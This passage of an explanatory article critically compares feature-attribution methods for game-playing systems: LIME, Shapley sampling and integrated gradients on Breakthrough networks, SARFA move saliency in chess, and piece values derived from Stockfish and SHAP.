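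That result is puzzling because integrated gradients and GradientShap differ here by 11 percentage points, yet according to the thesis they should give very similar attributions when the baseline carries no information. If the nine groups are of similar size, each figure for even positions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report neither the number of points on the path nor a completeness check, so numerical error is one possible explanation.

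### Removing pieces until the player loses

Another test looks for the smallest set of pieces a player needs to keep a winning position. The researchers chose positions in which the network slightly favoured the player to move, then removed that player's pieces one at a time, starting with those the attribution method ranked least important. The more pieces they could remove while the player was still winning, the better the ranking. LIME and Shapley Value Sampling did best, while occlusion and gradient times input did clearly worse than the rest. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact figures.

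Redundancy could explain why occlusion is good at finding one important piece but bad at this test. When either of two pieces is enough to win, occlusion gives both a score of zero, so a test that fixes the ranking at the start would remove both early and the player would lose. With LIME or Shapley values, the test would probably keep at least one of them longer. Recalculating the ranking after every removal would show whether redundancy is the reason.

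### The piece that wins

The remaining comparison does not change the position. Pálsson and Björnsson recorded which piece reached the far end in a self-play game, then checked how important each method rated that piece in the position four turns earlier, counting both players' turns. LIME and Shapley Value Sampling gave these pieces much higher scores than the other methods, and Occlusion gave them the lowest.

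Pálsson argues that games suit such tests because the value output predicts the result of continued play. An explanation of the value is therefore partly an explanation of how the game will continue, and researchers can check it against self-play.

A low score for the winning piece isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If a player has two pieces that could each break through, both should get low occlusion scores, even though one of them later wins the game.

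The test also needs a control that ignores the network. The winning piece is only two or three moves from the far end when the methods score it, so ranking pieces by how far they have advanced might do very well. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a method's success comes from information about the network.

### Why LIME and Shapley Value Sampling did better

Pálsson concludes that LIME and Shapley Value Sampling give much better insight into the network than the methods that use its gradients or layers. The 2022 paper suggests that these two methods capture interactions between pieces. The evidence for Pálsson's conclusion comes mostly from the last two tests, since DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were nearly as good at finding the most important piece. Access to the network's internals doesn't fully explain the results either, because occlusion needs only the network's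 outputs and still did badly in both of those tests.

Fractional pieces are a likely reason for the gap between Shapley values and integrated gradients. Suppose the network's output for a board of fractional pieces always equalled its average output over random boards where each piece's chance of being present equals its fraction. Halfway along the path, the slope for a piece would be the average effect of adding it to a board where each other piece has a 50% chance of being present. Averaging over the whole path gives every number of other pieces the same weight, as the Shapley value does, so the two methods would agree. With the same baseline, any real disagreement must therefore come from how the network responds to fractional pieces.

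Other work suggests that these methods should often agree. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that LIME's explanations of images resemble integrated gradients summed over the patches that LIME switches on and off. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) shows that Shapley values match integrated gradients averaged over baselines, up to second-order terms. But the methods use different inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes integrated gradients as fitting a linear model to the network's slopes while scaling the input continuously, whereas LIME fits one to the network's outputs while switching whole pieces on and off.

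Avoiding half-pieces isn't enough, however. DeepLIFT never runs the network on half-pieces, because it compares only the actual position with the baseline, yet its results were close to those of integrated gradients. LIME and Shapley Value Sampling avoid half-pieces too, but they run the network on many different combinations of pieces, which gives them direct evidence of how the pieces work together.

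Shapley sampling did less well in Connect Four, where the network's policy was often close to random when it was given few colours. In Breakthrough, captures regularly remove pieces, so many of the reduced boards resemble real positions, and the result of the game gives the value output a clear target on them.

### A model of the maps

A heatmap covers one position, so Pálsson and Björnsson also looked for patterns across many maps. They trained a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates another system's outputs, to predict the score an attribution method gives each piece. The surrogate used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and had eight inputs describing the piece and the position. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each input affected the predicted scores.

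The totals differ greatly between methods, so the table shows each input's share of the total effect.

| Input to the surrogate model | Occlusion | Shapley Value Sampling | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of the piece | 36% | 65% | 66% |
| Whether it is among the player's furthest pieces | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| Average position of the player's pieces | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Difference in number of pieces | 11% | 5% | 7% |
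| Average position of the opponent's pieces | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Number of captures available to the piece | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Whether another piece supports it | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Whether it supports another piece | 2% | <1% | 2% |

A piece's row matters most under all three methods, which fits a game where the goal is to reach the far end. Pálsson interprets the results as showing that the network's strategy is to advance a piece with others behind it to make the attack credible. The evidence that the network considers these supporting pieces is weak, because it rests on the average position of the player's pieces, while the two inputs that directly measure support have almost no effect. The average position is also the same for all of a player's pieces, so it may just reflect how far the game has progressed.

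Even the result for rows is limited, because the figures are averages of absolute values. They show that a piece's row changes its score but not which rows raise it. Pieces near their own end of the board can matter too, because they stop the opponent from breaking through. The researchers also don't report how accurately the surrogate predicts the scores. Moving a piece forward one row and recording the change in the network's value would test the proposed strategy more directly.

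### Faithful to the network, or right about the game?

All three tests against play assume that the pieces that matter in the game also matter to the network's value output. As in the Connect Four tournament, a faithful method can do badly when the network is wrong. If the value output doesn't depend on a defender that is holding back an attack, the method should give that defender a score near zero, even though removing it would lose the game. The results also depend on the policy output and the tree search, which can make up for an error in the value output.

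The network's values follow the results of ordinary play but are too extreme. A value $v$ corresponds to a winning chance of $(1+v)/2$, so an average value of 0.67 implies that the player wins about 84% of games, but the player won 74% in that group. An average of −0.68 implies 16%, but the player won 26%. Agreement with play is therefore reasonable evidence about the methods, but these figures don't measure how accurate the values are after a piece has been removed.

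The occlusion results suggest that the values may be less reliable there. Removing the piece that occlusion ranks lowest should barely lower the network's estimate, but it reduced the share of wins in even positions from 51% to 46%.

When a single piece is removed, the change in the network's own value is the occlusion score, so occlusion would score best by definition if we compared methods on that change. It is better to measure the change in the test that removes several pieces in turn. If a ranking preserves the network's value but not the wins, the ranking is faithful to the network, but the network's evaluation of the position is wrong.

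Positions that the network misjudges would also help to separate the pieces it relies on from the pieces that decide the game. When it confidently favours a player who goes on to lose, a faithful map should highlight the pieces that caused the error, even if they have no effect on the result.

Researchers could also create such errors deliberately. Elsewhere in the thesis, Pálsson removed all positions with a certain feature, such as a bishop advantage, from a chess network's training data and measured how much weaker the network became. A Breakthrough network trained with a similar gap could misjudge pieces that still decide games, and a faithful attribution method would then give those pieces the wrong importance too.

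## Chess: which pieces account for a move

The attributions for Breakthrough explained how the network rated a position. Chess players more often want to know why an engine chose a particular move, and a piece can be vital to the position without being a reason for the move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a saliency method for this question, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution). It removes one piece at a time and compares the engine's estimates for the available moves before and after.

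### Two faults and two corrections

In their main example, White moves a bishop to b6, where a knight on a4 protects it, and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen on d1 has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move much worse. The queen therefore stands out on maps based on the change in the position's value, as in one of the formulas of Greydanus and colleagues, or on the fall in the chosen move's estimated value, as in a method by Iyer and colleagues.

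The other fault is that a map based on the whole policy highlights pieces that affect only the alternatives to the chosen move. For example, removing Black's pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive but leaves the chosen move as good as before. The map highlights the pawn anyway, because removing it changes the moves' relative probabilities.

SARFA has one term for each fault. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the engine's estimate for move $a$ in position $s$, let $s'$ be the position without the piece, and let $\hat a$ be the move to explain. Specificity is the fall in the move's probability after a softmax:

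$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If all the estimates fall by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen move, applies the softmax to the others, and measures how far their distribution shifts:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq\hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad D = \sum_{a\neq\hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

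$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In an invented position, the engine rates three candidate moves, A, B and C, at 3, 2 and 1. It plays A, which has a softmax probability of 0.67. The position's value is the rating of its best move. The table shows the effect of four different removals.

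| Piece removed | New estimates for A, B, C | Value change, $\tfrac12(\Delta V)^2$ | Policy change, $\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\pi\rVert^2$ | Fall in A's estimate | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Pawn | 3, 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Rook | 3, 5, 4 | 2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |

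SARFA correctly gives the queen zero. It also ranks the knight, which makes A work, above the pawn, which only weakens C, even though the change in policy is the same for both. But the pawn still gets about two thirds of the knight's score. However good C becomes, $D$ can't exceed 1.31 here, so $K$ never falls below 0.43. $K$ would lower the pawn's score more if C had been almost hopeless to begin with.

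The rook lowers the value of both alternatives, and SARFA gives it the same score as the knight because raising the value of every other move by 3 has the same effect on the softmax as lowering A's by 3. Under Puri and colleagues' definition of relevance, a piece that affects only the other moves shouldn't be salient, but $K$ detects only changes in those moves' values relative to one another. The rook is arguably still a good answer for someone who wants to know why the engine preferred A.

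The scores also depend on the unit of the estimates. If the estimates for two moves differ by half a pawn, the better move gets a probability of 62% when the unit is pawns and practically 100% when it is centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The paper doesn't state the unit used for chess.

### What removing a piece does to a position

SARFA skips pieces whose removal would make the position illegal. It never removes a king, because a position needs both. It also skips a piece if removing it would expose the king of the player who has just moved to check. For example, if White is to move and a black knight is pinned to its king, the knight gets no score, even when White's move works only because of the pin.

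Removing a piece that shields White's own king leaves a legal position, but White is in check and most moves are no longer available. SARFA compares only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal, so the softmax covers just the few that deal with the check. It ignores moves that become possible because the piece is gone.

The piece that makes the chosen move poses a similar problem. Removing it makes the move impossible, so the formulas give it no score. Puri and colleagues' maps still highlight such pieces, so their program presumably has a separate rule for them.

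Removing a piece also changes the material balance. The softmax cancels this change only if every move loses the same amount. Suppose White's best move is worth 2 pawns, and a rook move that forces a draw by perpetual check is worth 0. Without White's queen, that best move might be worth −7, while the draw is still worth 0. The probability of the original best move falls from 0.88 to almost nothing, and the queen gets a SARFA score of 0.94 although it has no part in the move.

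Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show the importance of an empty square, and that it ignores dependencies between pieces because it removes them one at a time.

### Experts, puzzle solvers and other games

To test the maps, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that matter for each solution, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, which means a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 92% of the time. The two earlier methods did worse, as did $\Delta p$ alone, $K$ alone, and three other ways of combining the two. The AUC was still 0.92 after the researchers removed a random piece that either the experts had judged or SARFA had scored as unimportant.

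The pieces that make a move correct are not necessarily the ones that led the engine to choose it, as with the winning lines in Connect Four. A ranking that ignores the engine, such as ranking pieces by their distance from the move's destination square, would show how much of the 0.92 comes from information about the engine.

In the human study, 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles, with no map or with a map from one of three methods.

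| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text doesn't match these figures. It describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, but players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map. It also claims that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing approaches, and neither number follows from the table.

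The clearest difference is the gain of 15.7 percentage points from no map to SARFA. If every player attempted all 15 puzzles and the four conditions were equally common, each percentage rests on about 150 attempts, so a gain of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the map explains the engine's move, which is the solution to the puzzle, so it works as a hint. The study shows that SARFA gives better hints than the other maps, but it doesn't show whether SARFA describes the engine faithfully.

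The evidence from other games consists of examples. In a Go position, the program MiniGo tried to save three black stones by surrounding four white ones. SARFA highlighted the white stones and the black stones near them, while the method of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted almost everything on the board. In Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, Puri and colleagues blurred patches of the screen instead of removing pieces, and SARFA's maps looked more focused. They didn't measure this, but later tests by Huber and colleagues support it for Atari games. In those tests, SARFA was usually the best method for explaining the choice of action.

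### An engine that searches

Most of the chess experiments used Stockfish 10, which has no neural network. It looks ahead with alpha–beta pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the result, and rates the positions it reaches with handwritten rules. These maps are therefore not evidence about any network. Newer versions do rate positions with a network, and the developers removed the handwritten evaluation in 2023, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

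When an engine combines a network with search, an attribution to its final output reflects both. In one of Puri and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a queen on h7. The map highlights a rook and a bishop, because after the king captures the queen, the rook gives checkmate on h5 while the bishop guards the escape square g6. An engine can find this mate through search. The map could look the same even if the network gave the sacrifice a low probability and hardly responded to the bishop, because removing the bishop from the board also removes it from every line the search examines.

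A researcher can explain the network alone by switching off the search and applying SARFA's formulas to the policy logits instead of the engine's estimates. This takes one run of the network on the full position and one for each removed piece. If a bishop scores highly with search but near zero without search, the engine's search relies on the bishop, but the network's preference for the move doesn't.

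Puri and colleagues also show chess maps for a program they call LeelaZero. They link to a Go program of that name, but they probably mean Leela Chess Zero, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* says was adapted from it. If the estimates came from the program's search, these maps don't isolate the network either.

### SHAP and the value of each piece

Other researchers attribute the engine's evaluation of a position to its pieces. The simplest method is occlusion, which subtracts the evaluation without a piece from the evaluation with it. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish 17 to calculate this difference for over 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games. They took the median for each type of piece and scaled the medians so that a pawn is worth 1.

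| Source of the values | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Kaufman, grandmaster | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Derived from AlphaZero | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Removal, Stockfish 17 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The values for knights and bishops are close to the established ones, but those for rooks and queens are far too low. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluation to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose, so losing a queen instead changes the expected result by less than the difference in material suggests. If they are right, removing a piece correctly measures its effect on the engine's output, but that output is saturated.

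Removing one piece at a time also fails to divide credit when pieces depend on each other. A reader's comment on the Lichess post *The REAL value of chess pieces* describes a queen giving check on f7, protected only by a bishop. The queen and the bishop are each valued at about 20 pawns, partly because Black can take the queen if the bishop is removed.

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, averages over many combinations of pieces instead. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Spinnato first converts the engine's score $s$, in centipawns, into a winning chance for White:

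$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

An advantage of 200 centipawns becomes a 68% winning chance, and one of 900 becomes 96%. The conversion keeps forced mates, which engines represent by arbitrarily large scores, from dominating the averages. The kings always stay on the board, so the baseline is a position with only the two kings. Unlike an empty board, this position is legal, and it is a certain draw, with a value of 0.5. The contributions of the other pieces add up to the current winning chance minus 0.5.

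Many combinations of pieces are illegal, and leaving them out would leave gaps in the averages. When Spinnato's program meets an illegal position, it gives the move to the other player and tries again. If the position is still illegal, as when both kings are in check, the program assigns it a value of 0.5. Both fixes can distort the result. Changing whose turn it is can change who wins a sharp position, and if White is a queen ahead, the default value replaces a winning chance of about 96% with 50%. The piece whose addition made the position illegal then appears to lower White's winning chance by 46 percentage points.

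| | SARFA | *PAWN* | Spinnato |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Choice of one move | Evaluation in centipawns | White's winning chance |
| Pieces removed | One at a time | One at a time | Many combinations |
| Illegal positions | Skipped | Skipped | Other player to move, otherwise 0.5 |
| Change in material | Cancels if all moves lose equally | Counts in full | Counts, but less in lopsided positions |

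Averaging over reduced positions can reveal effects that a single removal would miss. In one position that Black is winning, White's pawn on f4 gets a contribution in Black's favour, because White could give checkmate in several of the reduced positions if the pawn weren't in the way. But those positions may have little to do with the game. Spinnato warns that a piece's contribution is not the change that would follow from removing it, and doesn't imply that the player should move or exchange it.

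The calculation is practical for up to about 14 pieces besides the kings, and takes around five minutes at that limit. Stockfish gets 5 seconds for the original position but 0.1 seconds for each altered one, so a tactic that it needs more than 0.1 seconds to find could distort the contributions. Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela in a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gives a white rook much more weight than Black's queen, while Leela gives them similar weight. The difference could come from the engines' networks, their searches or both.

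### Integrated gradients on chess networks

Integrated gradients requires a differentiable function, so it can't explain Stockfish 10 or the moves a tree search picks, but it can explain a chess network's own outputs. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) applied it to the value output of AlphaZero-style networks they had trained on over a million human games. They had expanded the input from 39 planes to 52. The additions included a plane marking all of one player's pieces, another marking the opponent's, and counts of material. The new inputs raised playing strength by about 97 Elo points, and the attributions were meant to show whether the network used them.

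With the average input as the baseline, the most influential new planes were the two that each mark all of one player's pieces. But each repeats information from the six planes for that player's separate piece types. As with the overlapping planes discussed earlier, a network could shift weight between the combined plane and those six without changing its output for any real position. The gain in Elo is therefore better evidence than the attributions that the new planes help.

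The planes for the kings received little attribution, which Czech and colleagues think may be misleading. A well-placed king raises the value and an exposed one lowers it, so their attributions can cancel when averaged over many positions. The choice of baseline can also make a plane's attribution low. One of the new planes contains a checkerboard pattern. If this pattern is the same in every position, it equals the average used as the baseline and gets an attribution of zero.

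Czech and colleagues also made square-by-square maps for two endgames in which each player has one bishop and the bishops are on squares of opposite colours. For these maps, the baseline was all zeros, which represents a board without kings. In 15 drawn examples, the average distance from the correct value of 0 fell only from 0.45 to 0.40, and five won examples showed no improvement, although they credit the new planes and a changed value output with much better evaluations of such endgames. They don't report removing pieces to check the maps.

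No published study seems to apply integrated gradients to Leela Chess Zero, although the software to do so exists. The lczerolens tutorial *Piece Value Estimation Using LRP* uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate piece values from two Leela networks. It relies on a library, described in *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), that also includes integrated gradients. Anyone who applies integrated gradients to Leela could compare the attributions with the change in the network's output when each piece is removed, provided they also remove the piece from the input planes for earlier positions.
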